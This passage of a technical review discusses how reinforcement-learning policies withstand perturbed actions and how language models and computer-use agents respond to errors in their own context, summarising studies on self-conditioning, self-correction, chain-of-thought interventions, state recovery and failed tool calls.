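| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The second-critic method scores highest in every comparison, but its lead over training with plain random noise is small under the strongest attack. The lead on Walker2d is 108 points, with standard errors above 300 for both methods, and even on Ant the difference could be due to chance. On HalfCheetah, the method retains a slightly smaller share of its score than ordinary TD3 (27% against 30%). Its advantage is more convincing against a weaker attack that picks the disturbance with the lowest ordinary Q-value. Under that attack, it scored 2,554 on Hopper, compared with 1,149 for random-noise training.

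The same idea worked better in some cases with PPO. On Hopper, the return under the strongest attack rose from 1,473 to 2,575, and the share of return retained rose from 46% to 75%. A version that used an ordinary critic to evaluate the disturbances reached only 1,852, so it seems to matter that the second critic estimates returns under continuing disturbances.

Adversarial training scored very poorly in this comparison, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, but the test may have been unfair to it. Tessler and colleagues built their method on DDPG, and in the noise-free tests of Shani and colleagues, ordinary DDPG scored only 1,611 on Ant and 2,729 on HalfCheetah. If the comparison kept DDPG as the base, much of the gap to TD3 is unrelated to robustness. The comparison also ran adversarial training with the settings recommended in 2019, while the new method had ε and ω tuned for each task. Still,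 adversarial training scored below even those DDPG results on both robots, so it probably lost some unperturbed performance.

How far does the new method's robustness extend beyond the disturbances it trained on? The paper trained a Walker2d policy with ε = 0.2 and attacked it at other strengths. These are the returns under the strongest attack:

| ε in the test | TD3 | TD3 with second critic |
|---|---|---|
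| 0.1 | 2,492 | 4,099 |
| 0.2 | 740 | 1,172 |
| 0.3 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 351 |

The trained policy is ahead at every strength, but it keeps 87% of its unperturbed return at ε = 0.1 and only 25% at 0.2, the strength it trained for. Training at 0.2 therefore doesn't ensure that a policy can safely withstand disturbances of 0.2. Random disturbances do much less harm, and the policy still earned a return of 4,463 under them at ε = 0.4. The tests covered different strengths and kinds of action perturbation but not changes of mass, so they don't show whether the robustness carries over to such changes, as Tessler and colleagues found with their method.

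The main drawback is computing time, most of which goes into the search for δ\*. For the same number of training steps, training on Walker2d took 5.41 hours instead of 1.87 with TD3, and 3.05 instead of 1.60 with PPO. However, the method often needs fewer steps. On HalfCheetah, it matched the unperturbed performance of ordinary TD3 after 2.35 hours, compared with 2.10 for TD3. It did not reduce unperturbed performance on any of the four robots, which is surprising for a method that optimizes partly for the worst case. As with the gains that Tessler and colleagues found, the robust objective may help the networks learn in some way unrelated to attacks.

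In a small maze experiment from the same paper, a ball has to roll past several walls to reach a goal. The TD3 policy takes a path close to the walls, where a small push would cause a collision, while the policy with the second critic stays farther away. This matches the cliff-walking result, except that here the learner estimated the danger from its critic, without having to hit the walls on purpose.

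RobustVLA applies a similar idea to imitation learning.

### Does maximum-entropy training already provide robustness?

If a widely used algorithm were already robust, none of this extra machinery would be necessary. The best candidate is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its options open. Its objective is

E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + βH(π(· | sₜ))],

where H is the entropy of the policy's action distribution. H is zero if the policy always picks the same action and largest if it picks all actions equally often. The coefficient β sets how much randomness is worth.

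Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy that always took the same route, while maximum-entropy training produced one that took many. When they put an obstacle in the way at test time, the first policy almost always hit it and the second often got around it. The test perturbed the environment, though, not the robot's actions.

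Their first theorem shows that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward when an adversary can alter the reward function within a certain budget. For example, in a one-step problem with four actions, suppose the adversary's budget is just large enough to allow it to leave the rewards unchanged. The most it can lower the agent's expected reward is then log 4 − H, where H is the policy's entropy. Spreading choices across actions reduces this loss. It is close to 1.39 if the policy almost always picks one action, because the adversary can concentrate on that action, and zero if the policy picks all four equally often.

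The second theorem extends this to changed dynamics, which makes it relevant to perturbed actions, since one can describe a replaced action as a change in the dynamics and the reward. It measures the change at each step by

log Σ P(s′ | s, a)/P̃(s′ | s, a),

where P̃ is the altered dynamics and the sum (or integral) runs over all actions and next states. If an adversary replaces actions with probability α, no ratio in the sum exceeds 1/(1−α), so the measure rises by at most −log(1−α) per step, or 0.105 at α = 0.1. By this measure, occasional replacement is a small change.

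However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the adversary's budget covers it. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode. In a deterministic environment with finitely many actions, the measure is log|A| per step even when nothing has changed, where |A| is the number of actions. A policy's entropy per step can't exceed log|A| either, so we can't conclude from this lower bound alone that the budget covers even one perturbation in such an environment.

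The guarantee also concerns a different reward from the one in the training objective. To be robust for a reward r, which must be positive, the agent has to train on

(1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a),

where T is the number of steps and H(s′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, so the agent avoids them. The entropy term requires some knowledge of the dynamics, unless they are equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine state plainly that maximum-entropy training is *not* robust for the reward it trains on, and most users train on the ordinary reward.

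In the two-route example, with the ordinary reward and β = 1, a maximum-entropy policy beside the drop steps off with a probability below 10⁻³⁹, because an action's probability shrinks exponentially as its Q-value falls. The policy therefore practically never experiences a fall during training. The entropy bonus also means that an extra option, even a terrible one, can only raise a state's value. The drop therefore never makes the short route look worse, and the agent has no reason to take the safe route unless it happens to offer more choices. SARSA, by contrast, learns to stay away from the drop because fixed random noise causes falls no matter how bad they are.

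Maximum-entropy training is thus better suited to problems with several good routes, one of which might become blocked, than to problems where one slip is disastrous. It needs no adversary or second critic, so it adds little computation. However, it reduces performance when actions are not perturbed, because Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with fairly large entropy coefficients, which make the policy sacrifice some reward to stay random. Developers can switch off the randomness after training to get the most reward from the policy, but they then lose the variety of routes that got the puck around the obstacle.

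## What does a language model do when its own earlier output contains errors?

A language model's mistakes stay in its context, so they can influence what it writes afterwards. To measure that influence, researchers perturb the model's past actions by inserting errors into its earlier output, then look at what it writes next.

### The number of steps before the first mistake

A useful baseline is a model whose earlier errors have no influence at all. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, whatever has happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon length H as the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives

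H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For s = 0.5, the horizon H is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69/(1−p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains on short tests can amount to large gains on long tasks.

They then tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the correct reply is −7.

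The main test used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would reach that point at the same turn. The models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when either was the whole task, but they had more trouble when they also had to maintain a running total.

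The horizon counts only flawless runs, so Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which is how often the model changed its previous total by the right amount, whether or not that total was correct. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, even though an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

### Self-conditioning

There are two obvious explanations for this fall. The context grows with every turn, and models often do worse with long contexts whatever they contain. The context also fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two as follows:

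1. Write an artificial history of the model's answers, in the format it normally uses.
2. Make a chosen share of those answers wrong.
3. Let the model continue from this history, and measure its turn accuracy at turn 100.

The history has the same number of turns whatever its share of errors, so length can't explain why accuracy differs between shares. With an error-free history, accuracy was generally lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

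Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, also became less accurate as the share of errors in their history increased. After an error-free history, they were almost perfect at turn 100, so greater size had largely removed the effect of length. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation treats a history full of mistakes as a pattern to continue, and that larger models are better at continuing patterns.

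Successful repairs scored as mistakes seem unlikely to explain the fall in turn accuracy. A model that replaced a wrong total with the right one would fail the turn-accuracy test, because the change from the previous total would be wrong. But without written reasoning, even the largest of these models couldn't reliably add more than about six values in one turn, so they had no practical way to recompute a total from 100 turns.

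Reasoning models, which write out their working before each answer, were largely unaffected by errors in their earlier answers. When Sinha and colleagues switched reasoning on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards these models for right answers instead of likely continuations, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn more independently. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. But the task was to keep a running total, and a model that ignores its last total has to add up all the values again, so it remains unclear how the models avoided the problem.

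Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one turn. In the same 2025 tests, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values at once with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. By the formula, a horizon of 2,176 at s = 0.8 corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps, although a reasoning model may also reach it by correcting mistakes before it answers.

Other remedies had mixed results. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't remove self-conditioning. Asking them to check the previous total first helped the Gemma3 models for a while, but the extra text filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. In this task the last total contains everything the model needs, but in other tasks an agent that deletes its old turns may lose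 instructions or results it will need later.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agents. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA (a set of research tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). This evidence is much weaker than the running-sum results because the researchers searched for agents that repeated their mistakes, and an agent that has misunderstood its task will also do that, even if its earlier output doesn't influence it.

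### What happens to the horizon formula

Self-conditioning breaks the formula's assumption that p is constant, since accuracy depends on how many errors are already in the context. It affects only the steps after the first mistake, because until then the model has no mistakes of its own to condition on. The horizon H counts the steps before that mistake, so self-conditioning doesn't directly shorten it. The early failures of Qwen3-32B must therefore have some other cause, such as the growing context.

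Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps while its history is error-free and on 5% of steps after its first mistake. Half of its runs are still flawless after 69 steps, which matches the formula for p = 0.99. But over 100 steps it makes 2.5 errors on average instead of 1. Putting its average accuracy over those 100 steps, 97.5%, into the formula would give a horizon of 28 steps, less than half the true value. The accuracy after an error-free history is enough to predict how many runs stay flawless, but predicting the total number of errors also requires the accuracy after histories with errors.

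### Carrying an old error forward

An earlier error can do lasting harm even if the model makes no new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows this with a 400-step bookkeeping task, run mainly on Qwen3-8B without reasoning. At each step the model receives a record with a code and two numbers. It replies with a count of the records so far, the code, and the sum of the numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead of the sum. The model's replies, right or wrong, stay in its context.

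Serval scored these parts of the task separately. Over 20 runs, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps. The model got the code or sum wrong at a fairly steady 0.4% to 0.5% of steps. Its risk of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. A single success rate for the whole task would show the decline, but not that most of it is in one skill. The decline partly reflects harder questions, because repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier can appear only late in a run. The model didn't miss more of the codes that recurred within 40 steps, but it reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first.

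The counter, which had been perfect, failed in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, while errors in the code and sum hardly changed. A block listing the codes seen so far roughly halved the risk of a duplicate error, but also made the counter fail in every run.

In a follow-up experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own replies around step 100 and let the run continue. The model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. But these reminders came from a program that already had the correct count, and an agent in ordinary use may not have such a program.

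After this perturbation the model adds 1 at every step, so its later replies would all be correct under a measure like turn accuracy but all wrong under one that compares each count with the true count. The model carries one error forward without making new ones, whereas self-conditioning is an increase in new errors.

### The same error in someone else's words

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognize it, or because it could recognize it but doesn't act. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tries to separate these cases by presenting the same error in two ways. In one, the error is at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. In the other, it is in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

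1 − (share of right answers after the model's error) / (share of right answers after the user's error).

Tsui tested 14 openly available models, none of them reasoning models, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's rate of right answers when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28.4% when it is its own has a blind spot of 64.5%, though the gap is 51.6 percentage points.

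The errors ranged from very simple ones, such as an answer that is off by one, to flawed solutions that language models had produced for mathematics problems. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. A reduction of that size would lower the average blind spot from 64.5% to about 7%. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but normally didn't.

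Tsui attributes this blind spot to training examples. In five common collections of examples for ordinary chat models, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections of reasoning examples, the median numbers of such words were 30 and 170. Further training on only 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, which supports this explanation.

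Models may correct their own errors less often than a user's partly because they can stop writing after their own. In Tsui's illustration, the model's reply contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model ends the reply there. When the same claim is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, which gives it a chance to solve the problem again. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error also makes it continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of who made the error and where it appears in the conversation.

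### Naming an error and recovering from it

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) examine the labels that chat software uses to mark text as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. They inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks where the model then failed to point out the mistake. Next they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a tool result or a block of system text labeled "memory".

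The experiments covered 12 combinations of model and task type, usually with 30 tasks each. In 10 combinations, at least one external label significantly increased the share of replies that explicitly rejected the claim. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim within the model's reasoning raised the share by only 6.7 points in one test, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect.

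The wording of the label also mattered. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly corrected the claim in 70% of replies when a system message labeled it "memory", but in only 30% when the same kind of message used a nonsense label. Plain brackets around the claim produced a similar rate, 33.3%. The system role alone therefore seems to add little, and much of the benefit comes from a label that suggests the claim can be checked.

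More explicit correction didn't clearly lead to more right answers. The table gives both measures for mathematics tasks.

| Model | Where the wrong claim appears | Reply names the error | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Model's reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Also in a "memory" block | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Model's reasoning only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
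| Llama-3.3-70B | Also in a tool result | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Also in a "memory" block | 86.7% | 56.7% |

When the error appeared only in its reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B never named it but still gave the right final answer 70% of the time, because it worked out the right value again. With the memory block, it named the error in 86.7% of replies but was right in only 56.7%, so in at least 30% of replies it rejected the wrong claim and still got the answer wrong. With only 30 tasks, none of the differences in final answers was statistically significant. A model can recover from an error, in the sense of reaching the right answer, without flagging it, so a monitor that searches transcripts for admitted mistakes would miss most of these recoveries.

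But silent recovery isn't dependable either. In another test, Chen, Su and colleagues used mathematics tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved correctly. When they put a wrong claim in the model's reasoning, it adopted the claim in its final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from outside. The prompt and choice of tasks differed from those in the table, which evidently made recovery much less frequent. The adoption rate for outside claims rose from 3.3% to 70% when the model was instructed to trust the memory block without checking it.

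Reasoning models needed new labels less. DeepSeek-R1 named the error in every trial, whatever the label, and gpt-oss-20B did so in 76.7% of cases without one.

### Changing a chain of thought midway

A chain of thought is the written working that a reasoning model produces before its answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on their own chains of thought, using chains that had led to right answers. They cut each chain at five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. Each model then continued its altered chain eight times. They counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

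The next table shows who wrote the new text and how much longer or shorter the reasoning became, not counting the insertion itself. The last column is the median across the nine models.

| Change | Source of the new text | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| A correct next step | Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a reasoning model | +6% |
| The whole chain so far in other words | Qwen2.5-32B | −37% |
| Random characters | A program | +18% |
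| An unrelated paragraph | Wikipedia | +158% |
| A wrong next step | Qwen2.5-32B | +16% |
| A false mathematical fact | Qwen2.5-32B | +20% |
| The start of reasoning on another topic | A language model | +35% |

Most models were nearly perfectly robust to almost all of these changes on mathematics, science and logic problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the clearest exception. Early changes did more harm than late ones. The strongest models, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, still reached the right answer more than 99% of the time after up to five wrong steps in a row, with a chance to reason between them.

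Most models needed few extra tokens to recover when the inserted text was wrong but on topic, and many when it was irrelevant. The averages that von Recum and colleagues report are much higher than the medians, partly because of one model. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as usual even after a *correct* step from another model, so most of its extra tokens are a response to the interruption rather than to an error.

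In normal reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, such as "let me check". That share jumped after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording the chain removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Although the rewording was meant to preserve the content, it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. The models were apparently skipping useful checks, so the shorter reasoning in the table is not a gain in efficiency.

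Adding "Wait" helped much less here than in Tsui's experiment. On logic problems, it raised robustness by less than 1 percentage point after a wrong step, but by up to 20.5 points after the beginning of a chain of reasoning about another topic. Reasoning models often write "Wait" after a wrong step anyway, which leaves little room for improvement.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They placed one of four kinds of text at the very start of a model's reasoning:

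- empty rambling, which the researchers composed from common filler phrases;
- reasoning about an unrelated question;
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- reasoning that led to a wrong answer, from a small 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Yang and colleagues inserted four kinds of unhelpful text into models' reasoning, three of them written by reasoning models. All four lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original level. Yet when the models were shown the same texts and asked whether they were helpful, most easily recognized the rambling and the unrelated reasoning as unhelpful. Larger models were better at recognizing unrelated reasoning but worse at recovering from a short piece of it. In 28 of the 30 failures that the researchers examined, the 70-billion-parameter model continued in the style of the inserted text. It expressed doubt in 29 of the 30, but it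 checked details of the wrong problem and never noticed that it was solving the wrong one.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after wrong solutions and after full-length reasoning about an altered question. Accuracy was still at most about half its normal level.

The two studies share four models, so the choice of models doesn't explain their disagreement. A more likely reason is how much sound reasoning remained. von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and kept the model's own correct work before it, so the model could return to that work. Yang and colleagues kept none of the model's work before the inserted text, and their longest insertions were complete solutions with a final answer. The problems also differed. Every model in von Recum and colleagues' study had already solved every problem. Yang and colleagues had wrong solutions only for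 questions that the small model had failed at least once in five attempts, which tends to select harder ones.

### Errors the model would not have made

Most of these experiments insert errors that the tested model didn't write. The inserted text may stand out, which can make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. In one example from von Recum and colleagues, a model responds to another model's step with "Wait", checks it and finds it correct. If unfamiliar wording alone can trigger a check, some of the recovery from inserted errors wouldn't occur after the model's own errors.

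Unlike an inserted arithmetic slip, a model's own error may also have a cause that is still present when the model checks its work. A model that believes a false formula will probably use it again and get the same result. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably couldn't recognize some of the rest at all, so the large gap for inserted errors is weak evidence of how many natural errors a prompt such as "Wait" would fix.

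Inserted text can also make recovery look harder than it is. A model working on a polynomial is unlikely to begin with a long discussion of photosynthesis, so its response to one reveals little about how it handles its ordinary mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues make a similar criticism of Yang's experiment, which they consider closer to an attack through the prompt. Sinha and colleagues point out that changing the answers in a history while leaving the correct working visible tests how a model handles a contradiction. Their main experiment avoided this because its histories contained only totals, but random wrong totals may still differ from the ones a model would produce.

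A fairer test of how a model handles its own mistakes would start from runs in which it made one by itself. Researchers could correct the mistake in one copy of the run, leave it in another, and let the model continue both. The difference in later accuracy would measure the harm from an error the model makes naturally, in its own wording and on problems where it occurs. Inserting text is still the better test when the perturbation comes from outside, for example when software runs a different tool call from the one the model wrote and records it in the transcript as the model's own.

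## Can language-model agents recover after a wrong action in their environment?

When a language-model agent notices that it has wrongly deleted a file, submitted a form or changed an account setting, it has to find out what the action changed, work out which further actions would undo the change, and carry them out. This takes more than correcting an arithmetic error in its reasoning, where the model can write the correct number and continue. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

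Agents often can't rely on outside software to undo a wrong action. Such software can sometimes reset the environment and replay the good actions, or use the browser's "back" function. But Bang and colleagues point out that resets are often impossible on live websites and operating systems, that replaying a long run takes a lot of resources, and that browser functions don't help with desktop programs. In the two benchmarks they use, OSWorld (Linux) and WindowsAgentArena, 87% and 79% of the tasks take place outside the web. Their evaluation method, ReTRACE, tests whether an agent can restore an earlier state by itself.

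### What counts as a restored state

Matching screenshots don't prove that an agent has restored a state. If an agent wrongly edits a hidden configuration file and then closes the editor, the screen looks the same as before but the file is still wrong. Bang and colleagues therefore define recovery by whether the original action has the same result. Let s be the target state, a the action originally taken there, and s′ the state that followed. A recovered state ŝ passes if a also leads from ŝ to s′, and the test extends to longer sequences of actions.

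Checking the hidden part of every intermediate state would be impractical, so ReTRACE checks the end of the task instead:

1. Run the agent on the benchmark's tasks and keep the successful runs. Replay each run's actions three times, and discard the run unless the task succeeds every time. About 64% of the runs survive this filter, which removes those where the environment responds unpredictably.
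2. Replay a run up to some step, which becomes the target state. Then instruct the same model to take a deliberately wrong action that leads far away from the task.
3. Let the agent act from there for a limited number of steps.
4. Replay the remaining actions of the original run. The recovery counts as successful if the benchmark's checker accepts the finished task and the screen after step 3 was almost identical to the target screen.

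Suppose an agent is about to right-align some text on a slide when a wrong action opens a terminal window. If the agent closes the terminal and nothing else has changed, its original clicks will still align the text, but they won't if it also closes the presentation.

This test is stricter than practical use requires, because it fails an agent that finishes the task by another route without restoring the earlier state. It can also miss damage. If the wrong action overwrites a file unrelated to the task, the screenshot and the task checker may both show no problem. ReTRACE could therefore pass a run with the kind of side effect that Bang and colleagues give as a reason for studying recovery.

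Human judges also reviewed cases where ReTRACE disagreed with another method. They sided with ReTRACE 82% of the time against a version without the screenshot check and 63% of the time against a version without the replay. Against GPT-5.4, they sided with ReTRACE in only 54% of 50 cases, which is close to chance. The evidence that the two checks work better together is therefore stronger than the evidence that ReTRACE gives better verdicts than a capable model.

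### Recovery with and without an instruction

Bang and colleagues tested five agents. Three use general-purpose models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B), and two, EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had extra training for operating computers. In the "implicit" condition, the agent keeps its ordinary task instruction and its full history, including the wrong action, and simply continues. The table shows how often the agents restored the target state on OSWorld in this condition.

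| Agent | Up to 2 steps allowed | Up to 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |

Three of the agents do worse with more steps. Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that extra steps don't cure poor recovery, but a simpler explanation is that an agent without a recovery instruction has no reason to stop at the target state. If it closes the unwanted window in one step and then continues the task, it will have left the target state by the tenth step, and ReTRACE will record a failure. Some of the failures behind the low rates in the last column may therefore be cases where the agent undid the mistake.

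In the "explicit" condition, the agent receives a screenshot of the target state and an instruction to return to it. Some versions add the action history or a summary of how the run reached that state. Explicit recovery outperformed implicit recovery by an average of about 18 percentage points across both operating systems.

The more than tenfold rise described in the paper's introduction can't apply to every agent and step limit, because a tenfold rise from Claude's 27% would exceed 100%. In one set of tests with the explicit instruction, UI-TARS restored the state 27% to 32% of the time, roughly two to four times its implicit rate, while EvoCUA did so at most 4.4% of the time. Ratios also become very large when the starting rate is close to zero, so the gain in percentage points is the better summary.

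Bang and colleagues conclude that current agents have a latent ability to recover. But besides encouraging the agent, the explicit condition tells it that something has gone wrong and shows it what the screen should look like. An agent would normally have to work out both for itself. The specialist agents gained less than the general-purpose ones, and Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forwards weakens recovery. However, the agents also differ in size and underlying model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

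### How much an earlier good state is worth

To test how much perfect recovery would help, Bang and colleagues took 83 OSWorld runs in which EvoCUA had failed and had another model mark the step where each run went wrong. Software then rebuilt an earlier state by resetting the environment and replaying the saved actions, and EvoCUA made five separate attempts from there. The starting point was the beginning of the task, the step before the error, a random earlier step, or a step chosen by a model.

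Every later starting point beat a complete restart. The advantage was largest with few attempts and shrank as repeated restarts had more chances to succeed. Even resuming from a random step helped, so much of the benefit may come from keeping completed work, and less from choosing exactly the right place to resume.

This experiment shows how much recovery could help if it always worked, and it includes only runs that had already failed. In a second experiment, the agent did the recovery itself during ordinary tasks. A separate model checked the run for errors after each step and chose the state to return to. The agent had up to ten steps to restore that state. The software then deleted the later part of the transcript and added a short note that the environment had been recovered. The next table gives the share of OSWorld tasks completed, with the spread over two runs.

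| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 |

The pattern fits the claim that recovery helps agents that are good at it and harms those that aren't, but the differences are about as large as the spread between runs. The clearest gain came from a separate three-run test of Qwen3.5-9B, where success rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when the agent also received the full history up to the target state. Three other ways of presenting the target raised success by only 0.8 to 1.7 points, and picking the best of four results tends to exaggerate the gain.

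Deleting part of the transcript also complicates the interpretation, because removing the agent's wrong actions from its context might help by reducing self-conditioning, even if the environment stayed the same. A useful control would delete the same text without trying to restore the environment.

Allowing more recovery attempts helped Qwen3.5-9B and UI-TARS but hurt EvoCUA, whose attempts more often took it further off course. Bang and colleagues describe two common mistakes that agents made after a failed restoration. In one run, the cursor happened to be on an alignment button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent scrolled as if the font menu were still open. The note that the environment had been recovered was false in such cases, which probably made matters worse.

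### A different path is not yet a failure

Many tasks allow several routes, so an agent doesn't always have to return to its original one. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, measured how far a web agent's path changes after a forced deviation. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, and its prompt at each step listed the actions available on the page. They removed the agent's first chosen action from that list and ran the agent again from there.

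In 38% of cases, the agent responded by choosing an action that wasn't on the list. The agent chose the same action in the altered and original runs in 28.1% of pairs one step later, 22.2% two steps later and 27.3% three steps later. The pages also differed. One step after the change, the overlap between their words was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same set of words.

Aghzal and colleagues wanted to know whether such pairs are similar enough for comparing the model's internal activations, and these figures show that they aren't. They are much weaker evidence about robustness. For example, if the task is to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, one run might open the "Shop" menu and then filter by model, while another filters by year first. The two runs may never choose the same action at the same step, yet both can find the car. Even a run that takes one harmless extra step and then repeats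 the original path exactly would stay one step behind, so it would count as disagreeing at almost every later step.

To measure recovery, the comparison would also need the share of altered runs that complete the task and the rate at which two unaltered runs agree. Unaltered runs can differ because live pages change and a model that samples its output can choose differently each time. If unaltered runs agreed only 35% of the time, 28% agreement would indicate a small effect.

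Other results from the experiment do not show the altered runs getting steadily worse. They chose unavailable actions less often than the original runs at the next two steps (by 8.5 and 6.7 percentage points) but more often at the third (by 12.1 points). Page overlap rose from 0.52 to 0.67 over the same steps, although some overlap is inevitable because pages on one site share menus and footers.

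The experiment changes what the agent sees rather than its actions. The agent picks a new action from a shorter list, and the browser tries to carry it out. A more direct test would let the agent choose freely and then have the browser click something else.

### When a tool call fails

A failed tool call is usually an omission, meaning the environment didn't carry out the action the model selected. The right response depends on the cause. The agent should repeat the call if a data service is briefly overloaded, correct the argument if it is invalid, and stop and tell the user if the service denies access.

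Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that models often fail to repeat a tool call after a temporary fault. When the fault appeared in the message that returns the tool's result, which is the usual place, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

Further tests varied how the model learned of the failure. The notice appeared in either the tool's message or a user message, and it sometimes included a sentence of guidance, for example that retrying the same call should work. The failed call was either kept in the transcript or removed, and the notice either opened a new turn or extended an old one. Since the guidance states the right action, the tests that include it measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose the fault.

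An initial study tested six models on 60 artificial scenarios, each with three kinds of error. Moving the error notice from the tool's message to the user's earlier message and deleting the failed call improved the next action in five models, even without guidance. Adding guidance to the tool's message also helped five models. When both versions included the same guidance, moving the notice still worked better in four models.

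However, deleting the failed call caused Llama-3.1-8B to keep calling tools after access errors that no retry could fix. Even with the sentence "Do not call any tool again", the model stopped in none of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed call stayed in the transcript and the notice followed in a new user message. These tests measured the agent's next action, whereas the earlier experiments on role labels measured whether a model named an error in its reasoning.

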